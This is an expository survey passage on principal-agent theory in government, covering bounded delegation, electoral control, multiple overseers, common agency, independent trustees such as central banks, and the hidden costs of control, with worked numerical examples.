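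Evidence on whether deck-stacking works is mixed. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examines how the agency running Medicare, the American health programme for older people, handled comments on a reform of doctors' fees. The agency responded more to doctors who expected to lose money than to those the reform was meant to help. Congress may have influenced the agency in other ways, but the comment process did not work as the theory predicts.

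### Limiting what the agent may choose

A legislature can restrict which decisions an agent may make, as well as the procedures it follows, and economists have worked out how tight that restriction should be. This problem, called bounded delegation, goes back to the economist Bengt Holmström's 1977 doctoral thesis. As *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes it, the principal cannot use payments to steer the agent and instead chooses a set of permitted actions, from which the better-informed agent picks.

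In a simple example, a town needs a flood barrier. The right height, θ, is between 0 and 1 metre. The town thinks every height in that range is equally likely, while its flood agency knows θ. The agency wants to build b = 0.3 metres higher than θ, perhaps because bigger projects bring it bigger budgets. The town's loss is the square of the error in height, so an error of 20 centimetres is four times as bad as one of 10.

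If the town doesn't delegate, its best choice is half a metre, and its errors are spread evenly between 0.5 metres too low and 0.5 metres too high. The average squared error for an even spread from −h to h is h²/3. Here h is 0.5, so the average is 0.25/3 = 1/12, or about 0.083.

If the town lets the agency choose any height, the barrier is always 0.3 too high. The loss is b², or 0.090, slightly more than the town would lose by ignoring the agency's knowledge.

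Now let the agency build any height it likes up to 1 − b, which is 70 centimetres. When the right height is below 40 centimetres, the agency adds its usual 30 and the loss is 0.09. When the right height is above 40 centimetres, the agency wants more than 70 but has to stop there. The errors in those cases run evenly from 0.3 too high to 0.3 too low, with an average square of 0.03. The first situation occurs 40 percent of the time and the second 60 percent, so the expected loss is

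0.4 × 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.03 = 0.054

or, for any b up to one half,

(1 − 2b) × b² + 2b × b²/3 = b² − (4/3)b³

The cap makes delegation worthwhile. It cuts the loss by 40 percent compared with giving the agency a free hand, and by about a third compared with not delegating. No other cap does better. When the agency builds to the cap, the town can tell only that the right height was between 40 centimetres and 1 metre. The average of those heights is 70 centimetres, so the town would have chosen 70 itself.

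| Conflict of interest (b) | Best cap | How often the agency chooses freely | Loss with no delegation | Loss with a free hand | Loss with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 80% | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 60% | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 40% | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 20% | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

As the conflict of interest grows, the best cap falls and the agency gets the outcome it wants less often. When the conflict reaches 0.5, the agency has no discretion. The cap matters most at the middle values in the table, because an agency with little bias needs little restraint, and when the bias is very large the principal gains little from consulting it.

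The cap works only if the town sticks to it. When the agency builds 50 centimetres, anyone who knows its bias can work out that 20 was right, and the town will be tempted to overrule it. But an agency that expected to be overruled would exaggerate more, and its choices would no longer reveal the right figure. Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, compare a binding rule with a principal who listens to advice and then decides. By their formulas, advice is worthless once b reaches 0.25, so at 0.3 the town's loss is back to 0.083. Even at 0.1, the agency can credibly say little more than "low" or "high", and the loss is 0.031, compared with 0.009 under the binding cap. In Washington, the vetoes that protect a disobedient agency may also help sustain such a commitment, because they make it harder for Congress to withdraw discretion it has granted.

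### How much discretion to give

The table keeps the information gap fixed. If the gap widens so that the right height could be anywhere from 0 to 2 metres, and the agency still wants an extra 30 centimetres, the town's loss from guessing rises to 0.333, four times what it was before. The best cap rises to 1.7 metres, and the agency chooses freely 70 percent of the time instead of 40. The town should therefore allow more discretion when the information gap is wider and less when the conflict of interest is greater.

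The town's loss with the best cap also rises, from 0.054 to 0.072. Discretion and losses rise together, even though the extra discretion is the right response and a tighter cap would increase the loss. Researchers who find bigger losses at real agencies with wider discretion have to allow for this.

American legislators seem to behave roughly as the model recommends. *Delegation and Lobbying* (Groll and O'Halloran, 2025) reviews work by David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran, and by John Huber and Charles Shipan, among others. Legislatures delegate less when partisan conflict is high, for example when one party holds Congress and another the presidency. They delegate more when an agency has expertise they lack. This fits the idea that legislators design their own controls, but a legislature can set sensible limits on its agents and still lose a lot to them.

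Similar reasoning applies to the choice of agent. A loyal official who knows nothing about flood barriers would do no better than the town's own guess, with a loss of 0.083, while a biased expert under a cap would reduce the loss to 0.054. *Personnel is Policy* (Bellodi, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) found that the heads of American agencies often face this choice when they assign staff to write rules, and tend to choose expertise over political agreement. As a result, career officials who disagree with the president oversee many important rules. Those rules take longer, attract more public criticism and are more likely to end up in court. The flood-barrier model leaves out these drawbacks.

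Congress is also sometimes better off with an agency whose views differ from its own. Groll and O'Halloran include in their model an industry that lobbies the agency to weaken its rules. If lobbying reliably makes a rule 10 points less strict than the agency intends, Congress gets the rule it wants from an agency that is 10 points stricter than Congress. An agency that shared Congress's views would produce a rule that was too lenient.

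All these calculations assume that the town knows how likely each height is. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a principal who doesn't know this and wants to minimize the worst-case expected loss. If b is no more than one half, no fixed limit on the agent's choices improves on full discretion by this measure. A random rule can do slightly better. When b is 0.3, the best one lowers the worst-case expected loss from 0.090 to about 0.081. It always allows one low default, forbids the choices just above it, and sometimes permits a higher range whose limits vary. Such a rule would be hard to justify to voters, because the agency's powers would depend on chance.

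### When the agent has to find out first

The example so far assumes that the flood agency knows the right height without effort. In practice, it would have to survey the river, and a cap can remove its incentive to do so.

If an agency has a free hand and skips the survey, it will build to 80 centimetres, which is the average right height plus 30. Its expected loss, measured from the height it wants, will be 0.083, and a survey would reduce that to zero. Under the 70-centimetre cap, a survey would reduce the agency's expected loss by only 0.021, because most of the time the agency will build to the cap whatever it learns. If the effort of surveying is equivalent to a loss of 0.05, the agency will do the survey when it has a free hand but not under the cap.

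An uninformed agency builds 70 centimetres every time, and the town's expected loss rises to 0.123, which is worse than under a free hand or no delegation. The town should loosen the cap rather than remove it. At 84 centimetres the survey is worth just over 0.05 to the agency, so the agency carries it out, and the town's loss falls to 0.059. That is only 0.005 more than the town would lose under the 70-centimetre cap if the agency already knew what the survey would show.

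Earlier work shows that principals can also push an agent to gather information by forbidding the safe middle options. An agency that may build only a low barrier or a high one can't choose a compromise to hide its ignorance, and it has more to lose from guessing.

Recent theory also considers paying for information. *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* (2025) studies contracts for an expert who decides how much to learn and what to report, when the principal has some independent evidence to compare with the report. In *Moral Hazard in Delegated Bayesian Persuasion* (2026), the principal can't see how carefully an intermediary has investigated and can tie payment only to the action that follows. Some kinds of investigation then cost the principal more than others, and it may have to settle for one it would not otherwise choose. These results apply more easily to consultants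 than to civil servants, whose pay rarely depends on what they report. Discretion may be the main reward a legislature can offer civil servants for doing the research.

Sometimes the information has to come from the regulated firm. Tai (2013), in *A Reverse Rationale for Reliance on Regulators*, gives the example of a drug company that decides how thoroughly to test a new medicine. If Congress judged the results itself, the company might run just enough trials to satisfy legislators under pressure to approve new treatments. A more sceptical Food and Drug Administration can insist on stronger evidence. So Congress may get better information by leaving the decision to an agency that disagrees with it, even if its own staff could interpret the trial results.

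## The view that the number of principals decides how well they control

The town in the flood-barrier example made decisions as if it were one person, but real towns have thousands of voters who want different things, and most officials answer to several bodies. Some political economists argue that having many principals changes how much an agent can abuse its power, even when that power and the information gap stay the same. They disagree about whether extra principals strengthen or weaken control.

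### One electorate and one incumbent

Voters can only decide whether to keep an incumbent in office; they can't impose a fine or adjust the salary to fit the results. The economist Robert Barro asked in 1973 how much control that choice gives them, and Ferejohn (1986) developed the idea in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*.

In a simplified version of their models, a governor can take up to T from public funds each term, and values the next term at a fraction d of the present one. Voters will re-elect a governor who takes no more than r. A governor who takes everything gets T and loses the election. One who keeps to the limit gets r every term, which is worth

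r + dr + d²r + … = r / (1 − d)

The governor obeys only if this is at least as much as T, so the lowest limit that voters can enforce is

r = (1 − d)T

If T is 100 and d is 0.8, the lowest limit voters can enforce on what the governor takes is 20. If they set the limit at 15, obeying would be worth only 75 to the governor, who would instead take the 100 and leave. If T doubles, the lowest enforceable limit doubles to 40. Even united and well-informed voters therefore lose more to a more powerful agent.

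A salary gives the governor something else to lose. With a salary of 10 a term, the lowest limit falls from 20 to 12. Voters spend 10 to prevent 8 of theft, which is worthwhile only if theft costs them more than the governor gains. If each dollar stolen costs the public three, as with the mayor's thin road, preventing that theft saves them 24.

The threat of defeat restrains politicians only if they always have another term to lose. In Barro's model, politicians retire at a known date, so nothing restrains them in their last term. Voters then have no reason to elect anyone to a last term, so nothing restrains politicians in the term before it either, and so on back to the first term. Ferejohn avoids this problem by treating the incumbent as a party that lasts indefinitely and disciplines its own members.

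Voters in Barro's model also know what the governor has done, whereas those in Ferejohn's know only how well off they are, which depends on the governor's effort multiplied by luck. They set a standard for re-election, and the governor, who knows beforehand how lucky the term will be, either does just enough to meet it or gives up. A low standard lets the governor make little effort and still be re-elected, but raising it makes giving up more likely. In Ferejohn's numerical example, the governor gives up half the time. Officials can gain more from office when they have more information that voters lack.

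Ferejohn concluded that voters should apply the same standard at every election. Gieczewski and Li (2023), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, found a mistake in his derivation. If voters will be more lenient later, office is worth more now, and the incumbent works harder to keep it. The best standard therefore starts high and falls over time. In the same example, if defeated incumbents can never return to office, the probability of re-election rises from 50 percent at the first election to 62 percent at the second and eventually to about 68 percent. Rising re-election rates do not necessarily mean that voters have lost control.

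A more serious objection is that voters may not carry out their threat. In Ferejohn's model, voters lose nothing by replacing a governor, because all politicians are equally able and selfish. But if the governor is abler than her likely replacement, voters may prefer to keep her even after she takes more than the limit, and she knows this. Snyder and Ting (2008), in *Interest Groups and the Electoral Control of Politicians*, quote the economist Timothy Besley's judgment that the pure re-election model is "rather fragile" for this reason.

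In Snyder and Ting's model, interest groups bid for an incumbent's decisions. Voters can still punish bad behaviour and select better politicians, provided their votes can depend on what happened in earlier terms. But above-average incumbents face little discipline. Voters have more control when there are interest groups on opposite sides of them than when there is only one group.

### Voters who can be played off against one another

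Suppose the governor's voters live in three equal districts. If they acted together, they could hold the governor to 20 and keep 80. Instead, each district votes to re-elect the governor if it receives its own share of the 80, about 27. The governor needs only two districts to win, so he spends a total of 53 on two of them, gives the third nothing and keeps 47.

The neglected district would do better to ask for 26 and replace one of the districts in the majority. The district it replaces can then ask for 25. Ferejohn shows that the districts keep undercutting each other until they all ask for nothing, and the governor keeps the whole 100 and still wins. A challenger can't help the voters by promising more, because the challenger would have the same incentives once in office.

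Ferejohn's remedy is for all voters to base their votes on an aggregate measure. If all three districts reject any governor who delivers less than 80 in total, the governor no longer gains by neglecting one district, and the voters regain the control they had when they were united. They still have to agree on the measure, and they will disagree about which is best. A standard based on the total also doesn't ensure fairness, since a governor could meet it by spending all 80 in one district.

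The fall to zero is surely too extreme to describe real elections, where districts don't announce prices and then cut them. But even without undercutting, the governor can keep 47 instead of 20 by working out whose votes aren't needed.

In this argument, control depends on how voters judge the governor, not on how many voters there are. A million voters who judge by the national economy can hold the governor to 20, but three who judge by their own benefits have no control. Ferejohn thought this might help explain why researchers had found so many people voting on the state of the national economy instead of their own finances.

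### Overseers who leave the work to others

Voters act through a single election, whereas a government agency may answer to several legislative committees, each of which can investigate it, do it favours or embarrass it in public. Gailmard models committees that all want the same thing from the agency, so any loss of control comes from the number of committees rather than from disagreement among them.

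The agency in this model carries out a project and knows how much the project needs to cost. Any committee can pay for an audit to find out. Committees follow one another's work, so the others soon learn the result, and all of them can use it to demand a lower price.

Suppose an audit costs 10, paid by the principal that orders it, and saves 24, which the principals share equally. A single principal orders the audit and gains 14. With two principals, each receives 12 if either orders the audit. A principal that expects the other to do nothing gains 2 by auditing, but one that expects the other to audit does better to wait and receive 12 without paying.

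One possible equilibrium is that each audits with some probability q. They are willing to leave it to chance only if an audit is worth exactly what it costs:

12(1 − q) = 10

This makes q, the probability that each principal audits, one-sixth. The chance that at least one of them audits is 1 − (5/6)², or about 31 percent, and their combined expected gain falls from 14 to 4. In two other equilibria, one principal always audits and the other never does. The combined gain is then still 14, but the principal who audits gets only 2 of it, so each has reason to insist that auditing is the other's job.

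With three principals, each one's share of the saving is 8, which is less than the cost of an audit. Nobody audits, even though an audit would leave them better off by 14 in total.

This problem arises only for audits of moderate cost. An audit that cost 2 would be worth ordering for one principal acting alone, and one that cost 30 would not be worth ordering at all. McCubbins and Schwartz's "fire alarms" help here because legislators spend almost nothing to get complaints from the public. Gailmard replies that outsiders may not know an agency's true costs and so can't complain about them.

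Making audits more reliable can leave principals worse off. Suppose that two principals share the saving of 24, an audit costs 2.6, and each audit independently uncovers the truth 60 percent of the time. A second audit is worth 2.88 to whoever orders it, so both principals audit and they learn the truth 84 percent of the time. If the success rate rises to 70 percent, a second audit is worth only 2.52, because the first has probably already uncovered the truth. One principal can then stop auditing, which lowers the chance of learning the truth to 70 percent and their combined gain from about 15 to 14.2. This outcome isn't inevitable, since in another equilibrium both almost always audit. Gailmard (2002), in *Principal Agent Models of Bureaucratic and Public Decision Making*, suggests that overseers may have an interest in limiting how effective their oversight is.

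Private rewards can give a principal enough reason to order an audit. If exposing waste brings a committee chair publicity worth 3, an audit is worth 11 instead of 8 to each of three principals, and one of them will order it. Gailmard also suggests that Congress may have expanded its committee staff in 1946 partly to make oversight easier for each committee.

### Paying the same agent

Principals who reward an agent separately run into similar problems. Economists call this arrangement common agency. *Reform for Sale* (Lefebvre and Martimort, 2023) describes the standard model, which Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston published in 1986. Each principal offers a payment for each possible decision, and the agent chooses which offers to accept and what to do.

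Suppose an aviation regulator is deciding whether to allow night flights. Airlines would gain 70 and residents would lose 50. The residents offer up to 50 for a ban, the airlines offer slightly more for permission, and the regulator allows the flights and collects just over 50. The decision is efficient because the gain exceeds the loss, and Bernheim and Whinston's main result is that such competition can always lead to an efficient decision. If the residents had not been organised, the airlines could have got permission for almost nothing, even if the residents stood to lose 90 and allowing the flights was inefficient.

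Lefebvre and Martimort think the standard model is too optimistic, partly because it cannot explain why some groups stay out of politics. They assume instead that principals cannot see how hard the agent works, and can pay for success but cannot collect money from the agent after a failure. Under these assumptions, principals who want the same thing pay the agent too little for it.

For example, several ministries might want a customs chief to stamp out bribery at a port, which would be worth 100 to them together. For the chief, the effort needed to raise the chance of success to p is as bad as losing 50p², so a bonus of T for success leads the chief to choose p = T/100. A single ministry that gains the whole 100 would offer a bonus of 50, which gives a 50 percent chance of success. Two ministries that gain 50 each would offer about 17 each, because each bonus also benefits the other ministry,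 and the chance of success falls to 33 percent. With three ministries that share the gain equally, the chance is 25 percent.

If one of two ministries has 80 at stake and the other has 20, the second offers the chief nothing. The first offers 40, and the chance of success is 40 percent. So the number of ministries with an interest in clean customs is a poor guide to how hard the chief will work. Whether one of them has enough at stake to pay for most of the effort itself matters more.

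Avinash Dixit used a related model in *The Making of Economic Policy* (1996) to explain why governments rarely give officials strong financial incentives. A bonus that depends on results makes an official's income risky. A principal who strengthens the bonus has to compensate the official for the extra risk but shares the benefits with the other principals. If a single principal would let an official keep half of every dollar saved, two acting separately would together offer a third, and three would offer a quarter.

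Principals with different aims weaken incentives further. If a finance ministry rewards a hospital for cutting costs and a health ministry rewards it for treating more patients, the two rewards partly cancel out. Weak incentives can make abuse more likely, because an official who gains little from good work has less to lose by taking a bribe.

Much of the damage from separate rewards depends on the information gap. Tirole's legislature asked an old power plant for smaller savings to avoid overpaying a modern one. In Gailmard's model, two principals who don't know the agency's costs each make this kind of adjustment, so the agency faces it twice. If an audit reveals the true costs, neither principal needs to make the adjustment, and two principals can do as well as one.

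### The case for several overseers

The political scientist Martin Landau argued in 1969 that reformers who removed duplication from government might be removing its safety margin. Engineers install backups because they can make a system more reliable than its parts. If two brakes each fail one time in ten, independently of each other, both will fail at once only one time in a hundred.

The same arithmetic applies to the mayor. He gains from stealing if his chance of punishment is below 25 percent, so one auditor with a 20 percent chance of catching him and getting him punished would not deter him. Two independent auditors of the same quality raise the chance to 36 percent, which is enough to keep him honest.

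Free-riding could undo this, but only if it cut each auditor's chance of success from 20 percent to about 13 percent or less, which would make theft profitable again. Two auditors who are each a quarter less effective would still deter a mayor whom one diligent auditor would not. In Gailmard's two-principal example, each principal's chance of auditing falls from 100 percent to 17 percent, too large a drop for a second auditor to make up for.

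Landau's arithmetic also holds only if the auditors fail independently. Two auditors who both rely on the mayor's accounts will miss the same false invoice. Michael Ting showed in 2003 that duplicate agencies may not make government more reliable, because each can leave the work to the other.

Jonathan Bendor developed Landau's argument in *Parallel Systems* (1985), which treats overlapping agencies as possible rivals as well as backups. Rivalry can narrow the information gap. In Niskanen's model, a bureau can overcharge the legislature because only the bureau knows its costs. A legislature that can compare the bureau's price with a rival's is harder to fool.

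James Madison argued for dividing power in 1788, when he defended the proposed American constitution. He wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition", so that officials would restrain one another even if none of them was especially virtuous. Torsten Persson, Gérard Roland and Guido Tabellini built an economic model of this idea in 1997. They found that separating powers can reduce or increase abuse, depending on how the constitution divides the work.

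The example of the governor who could take 100 shows why. Suppose a president and a legislature replace the governor, and each can draw on the treasury without the other's consent. Each must be allowed enough per term to stop it from seizing everything the other leaves:

r = 0.2 × (100 − r)

This gives about 17 each. Together they take 33, while a single governor could be held to 20.

Suppose instead that the president sets the total budget and the legislature divides it. Public services cost 40. If the president asks for more than voters will accept, the legislature pockets the extra money and the voters remove the president, so the president has no reason to ask. The legislature can seize at most the whole budget. With a budget of 50, providing the services and keeping 10 every term is worth 50 to the legislature, the same as seizing the whole budget once. Voters can therefore hold the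 politicians to 10 a term, half of what a single governor would take.

This second arrangement works only if the two branches don't collude. If the president raised the budget to 100, the legislature could seize all of it and would be 50 better off, so it could offer the president up to 50 to raise the budget. A president who valued staying in office at less than 50 would be tempted to accept.

Dividing a regulator can make it harder to bribe. In the power-company example, the legislature had to offer a single regulator $10 million for proof of a modern plant, to match the largest possible bribe. If two regulators hold the same proof, the company has to silence both, so it can give each only $5 million in benefits. The legislature then needs to offer only slightly more than $5 million to the first to report. Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort reached a similar conclusion in 1999, using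 a model in which each regulator learns something different about the firm.

In Olken and Pande's permit example, having to pay two officials hurt the public because it raised the total bribe and drove firms away. Here it helps the public because the company is buying something the public doesn't want it to have.

### Two regulators over one firm

*Coordination and the Provision of Incentives to a Common Regulated Firm* (Caro Burnett and Carrasco, 2011) combines several of these effects in one model. A firm's manager can work to cut the cost of a project, but can also engage in self-dealing, which means inflating the cost and pocketing the difference, for instance by overpaying a friend's company for supplies. Regulators can set a target for the project's cost and monitor the firm to recover some of what the manager takes.

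The table below comes from their formulas. An ideal firm would score 100 for cost-cutting and zero for self-dealing. The figures are for a firm whose costs are high enough that regulators would reduce their demands by 30 points to avoid overpaying more efficient firms.

| Arrangement | Share of self-dealing recovered | Effort to cut costs | Self-dealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One regulator | 0% | 85 | 15 |
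| Two, fully coordinated | 10% | 80 | 10 |
| Two, monitoring together but paying the firm separately | 20% | 60 | 20 |
| Two, monitoring and paying separately | 30–60% | 40–55 | 0–15 |

Self-dealing falls from 15 with one regulator to 10 with two who coordinate everything. If the two monitor together but set their payments separately, self-dealing rises to 20, which is worse than with one regulator. Each relaxes the cost target to avoid overpaying, as in Gailmard's model, and the looser target gives the manager more room to inflate costs.

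When the regulators also monitor separately, self-dealing falls below the level under one regulator, although the firm works much less hard to cut costs. Uncoordinated overseers monitor more in this model, which is nearly the opposite of Gailmard's result. The results differ because one audit makes another less useful in Gailmard's model, whereas here each regulator's monitoring makes the other's more effective. This might be true of a tax office that sees a firm's income and a customs office that sees its imports, because they may detect a false invoice only by comparing records.

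The example favours two regulators because it assumes that a single regulator can't recover anything. There is also an equilibrium in which neither regulator monitors because each expects the other not to. As in Gailmard's model, the number of principals makes no difference if they know the firm's costs, because either one regulator or two can then pay the firm so that it has no reason to inflate its costs.

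### When another principal helps

The effect of adding principals depends on whether each can act alone. Suppose that three bodies each have a 50 percent chance, independently of one another, of acting on proof that a mayor has stolen. If any one of them can dismiss him, he has an 87.5 percent chance of losing his job. If all three must agree, he has a 12.5 percent chance. A constitution that adds a new watchdog but requires its consent for every dismissal may therefore make officials harder to remove.

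Disagreement among principals matters most when they have vetoes. The agency's freedom then depends on how far apart their preferences are, and adding a principal increases it only if that widens the range. In the earlier pollution example, the agency was safe anywhere between the House's 20 percent and the president's 80. Without the president, the upper limit would have been the Senate's 50. Adding the president therefore doubled the agency's range, but adding a fourth body that wanted 60 would not widen it, because 60 is already between 20 and 80.

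When the principals agree and the problem is free-riding, they can share the cost. The three principals who would not each order an audit for 10 could each contribute 3.33 to a joint auditor and receive 8 in return. They would need a way to make everyone pay, since each would prefer that the other two covered the bill. A joint auditor also gives a dishonest agent only one body to bribe, a danger that Laffont and Martimort's separate regulators were meant to reduce.

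## The view that tight control can be the greater danger

Most of the remedies so far give principals more control over their agents, on the assumption that principals will use it well. Some economists and political scientists doubt this. Principals may be unable to keep their own promises, or may want to use the agent for their own abuses. Close supervision may also discourage officials who would have worked honestly without it, and in a thoroughly corrupt country there may be no honest principal to supervise them.

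### Promises a government can't keep

The standard example is inflation. Suppose a government promises stable prices, and firms and workers agree wages on that basis. A burst of inflation would then make labour cheaper and create jobs, so the government is tempted to break its promise. In a simplified version of a model that Robert Barro and David Gordon published in 1983, the government's benefit is

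4(π − πᵉ) − π²/2

where π is inflation in percent and πᵉ is the inflation people expected. If people expect none, the government does best by choosing 4 percent, which gives it a benefit of 8. But people can work this out, so they expect 4 percent and set wages to match. The government still chooses 4, because stable prices would now cause a recession and leave it with −16 instead of −8. It ends up with inflation, no extra jobs and a loss of 8. A government that could bind itself to stable prices would lose nothing.

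The government can do better by handing the decision to somebody who disagrees with it. A central banker who gives jobs only a quarter of the weight the government does would choose 1 percent, and the loss would fall from 8 to 0.5. This works only if the government can't overrule or dismiss the banker. Better information wouldn't help, because nobody in the example hides anything and the loss comes from the principal's own freedom to act.

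In *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, Majone (1998) argues that the need to make credible promises is probably the main reason governments now delegate to independent bodies. He points out that the need for expertise can't be the whole explanation, because politicians write very detailed tax laws themselves and can hire advisers.

Majone's main example is public utilities, whose assets are worth little in any other use. Suppose a water company needs $15 million a year, $10 million to recover the cost of its pipes and $5 million to run them. Once the pipes are in the ground, a government could cut the company's revenue to $6 million to please voters, and the company would keep operating. A company that expects this won't lay the pipes. If customers value the water at $30 million a year, they lose the $15 million gain they would have had at a fair price. Cities regulated American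 utilities through the nineteenth century, but between 1907 and 1922 nearly thirty states created utility commissions. Majone cites economic historians who argue that the states did this to stop cities from imposing terms that would scare off investors.

### Agents and trustees

Rasmusen (1998), in *A Theory of Trustees, and Other Thoughts*, suggests that officials whom the government can't overrule, such as independent central bankers and judges, are more like trustees than agents. In a legal trust, the settlor sets the rules and the trustee administers the property for the beneficiaries. A mother might leave money in trust for her son's education. If she later wants to spend it on a car instead, the trustee should refuse, whereas an agent would have to hand it over.

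A principal both delegates power and bears the result, but a trust splits these roles between a settlor, who delegates, and a beneficiary, who bears the result. The legislature that sets up a central bank is the settlor and the public is the beneficiary, so the bank can disobey the legislature and still be doing its job. Majone (2001), in *Nonmajoritarian Institutions and the Limits of Democratic Governance*, wanted this fiduciary principle to be central to how such bodies are governed.

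The European Commission proposes and enforces European Union law. *The Lamfalussy Reform in the EU Securities Markets* (De Visscher, Maiscocq and Varone) quotes Majone's view that agency theory fits the Commission when it fills in the details of laws, supervised by committees of national representatives. In his view, the theory doesn't explain why the treaties let the Commission propose laws and police the member states independently. Majone thinks the governments granted those powers to make their own commitment to integration credible.

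The evidence for this view is weaker than the reasoning behind it. De Visscher and colleagues examined a reform of securities regulation and found support for the agency account, since delegation had sped up lawmaking, but they had much more trouble assessing whether the Commission and the national regulators acted as trustees. Franchino (2002) examined 601 provisions of European legislation and tried to separate delegation for efficiency from delegation for credibility. Legal constraints on the Commission were generally more associated with delegation for credibility, which he called surprising. Governments seem to have constrained the Commission where, under the theory, they should have left it free. Perhaps some constraints, such as a duty to give reasons, make a trustee more credible, or governments may never have wanted a trustee.

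### When the principal is the abuser

Miller and Whitford (2016) go further than Majone in *Above Politics*, arguing that politicians are also subject to moral hazard and that an obedient bureaucracy lets them act on it. In their account, bureaucracies can help keep property rights and contracts secure only if they are insulated from politics.

The mayor who stole from the road budget, for example, is the residents' agent, but he is also the principal of the town engineer, who measures the gravel. Suppose that when the engineer's job is safe, her reports give the mayor a 30 percent chance of punishment, which deters him because theft stops paying at 25 percent. If he can dismiss her and the chance falls to 10 percent, he steals, so tighter control of the engineer leaves the residents worse off.

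Majone reports a British case of this kind. The first head of the National Rivers Authority, which regulated water pollution, resigned, allegedly because a minister had pressed him not to set strict discharge limits for a textile firm near the minister's constituency. An open override is easier to defend because everybody can see who is responsible, as they could when Germany's economics minister rejected the Cartel Office's decision against a merger between Daimler-Benz and the aerospace company MBB.

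Miller and Whitford trace officials' autonomy to political stalemate. In the earlier pollution example, disagreement among the House, the Senate and the president left the agency free to choose within a wide range. McCubbins and colleagues regarded that freedom as a danger, but Miller and Whitford think it can make an agency's promises credible. They recognise that autonomous officials might become more abusive. To prevent this, they rely partly on long-term cooperation, in which staff work harder in exchange for autonomy, but mainly on professional norms. An engineer who approves a road built too thin risks her standing among engineers as well as her job.

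### Who controls the trustee?

One objection is that an industry can capture a trustee as well as an agent, and the public cannot easily remove a captured trustee. If the water company wins over an independent regulator and gets its revenue set at $25 million, customers gain only $5 million a year instead of $15 million. They are still better off than with no pipes, so a captured trustee can be preferable to a government nobody believes. But the town might have reassured the company with a contract that courts would enforce, without giving any regulator that much discretion.

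Independence can also make secrecy easier. Majone cites the economist Cento Veljanovski's complaint that British utility regulators had an incentive not to explain their decisions, because unexplained decisions gave courts little to review. The regulators were prepared to withhold even basic facts, such as whether prices bore a reasonable relation to costs. Professional norms are only a partial safeguard, because a regulator and the firm it regulates often employ people from the same profession.

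Majone's solution is to protect officials from political orders but make them publish their rules, give reasons, hold hearings and answer to courts. He observed that American agencies were more independent than European ones and also more accountable. This arrangement allows punishment for misconduct while protecting officials who merely disagree with the government. American presidents, however, have contested the limits on their power to dismiss agency heads.

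Legislatures may also delegate the wrong tasks. In *Why Do Politicians Delegate?*, Alesina and Tabellini (2005) model politicians who want re-election and rents from office. These politicians do delegate, but generally not the tasks that would be best for society. A politician who profits from awarding contracts will want to keep that power and may be happy to hand over risky decisions that could attract blame. Trusteeship could therefore be hardest to get where abuse by principals is worst.

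There is also a democratic objection to independent bodies, because elected principals can transfer their powers but not their legitimacy, as Majone accepts. *Reversing delegation* (2022) describes a backlash against independent bodies whose decisions are not merely technical. A change in interest rates, for example, helps either savers or borrowers at the other group's expense. A borrower who loses out can reasonably ask why nobody she voted for made the decision. In the inflation example, everyone gains from binding the government, so the case for a trustee is much stronger there than for decisions that divide the public.

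### Officials who care about the work

The political scientist John DiIulio studied the US Federal Bureau of Prisons and in 1994 described some of its staff as "principled agents", who did not shirk, subvert policy or steal even when they had little material incentive to refrain. The American Interest's *Principled Agents* (2013) adds that lower-level staff often have the expertise and local knowledge to make better decisions than their superiors.

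Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak worked out in 2005 what such motivation is worth to an employer. The customs chief from the previous section illustrates their argument. A single ministry that valued a clean port at 100 offered him a bonus of 50, which produced a 50 percent chance of success and an average gain to the ministry of 25. Suppose instead that the chief cares about a clean port as much as he would about a bonus of 40. The ministry can then cut the bonus to 30 and get a 70 percent chance of success. Its average gain rises to 49, more than any bonus could achieve with a chief who didn't care about the port.

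Motivation can also replace inspections. Suppose an official would feel ashamed of stealing even if nobody found out, and that the shame is as bad as losing M dollars. Abuse then pays only when

G > pF + M

The mayor could gain $100,000 (G) by stealing and would lose $400,000 if punished (F). If the chance of punishment is 10 percent and his shame (M) is worth $70,000, his expected punishment of $40,000 plus his shame comes to $110,000, and he stays honest. The town then introduces intrusive inspections that double the chance of punishment to 20 percent, but he resents them so much that M falls to $10,000. The total is now $90,000, and he steals. The inspections backfire because they add $40,000 of expected punishment but remove $60,000 of shame. If his shame had fallen by less than $40,000, the inspections would have made theft less attractive.

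Whether control really reduces motivation by that much is an empirical question. The best-known evidence comes from a laboratory.

### The hidden costs of control

Kosfeld and Falk (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, paired students as principals and agents. Each agent had 120 points and decided how many to give the principal, who received two points for each one given. Before the agent chose, the principal could either require a minimum, fixed at 5, 10 or 20 points depending on the group, or leave the agent free.

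A selfish agent would give nothing if free and exactly the minimum if controlled, so setting a minimum should always pay. On average, the opposite happened:

| Minimum available | Average given when free | Average given when controlled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 26.7 | 25.4 |

Most agents gave less when controlled. Most of those who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust. With a minimum of 5, control cut the principal's income by about half, but with a minimum of 20 the difference was too small to be statistically significant. A minimum of 40 would have earned the principal more than trust did, even if every agent had given only the minimum. The experiment is therefore a warning mainly about weak controls, which can offend honest agents without doing much to restrain the others.

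Later experiments generally found that control did less harm. Anthony Ziegelmeyer and colleagues repeated the low and medium versions four times, and *The Hidden Costs of Control*, in FORRT's replication atlas, classes their outcome as mixed. The repeats largely confirmed that some agents hold back when controlled, but the effect was usually too small to make control a mistake. In a related game with 440 German students, average effort rose with the level of control, and principals earned the most at the strictest level. About 28 percent of the agents in the laboratory reduced their effort under control in most rounds, compared with 17 percent of those who played online. About half did the minimum in most rounds whatever the principal chose. Control may therefore do less harm when principal and agent are distant strangers, as a ministry and a remote office often are.

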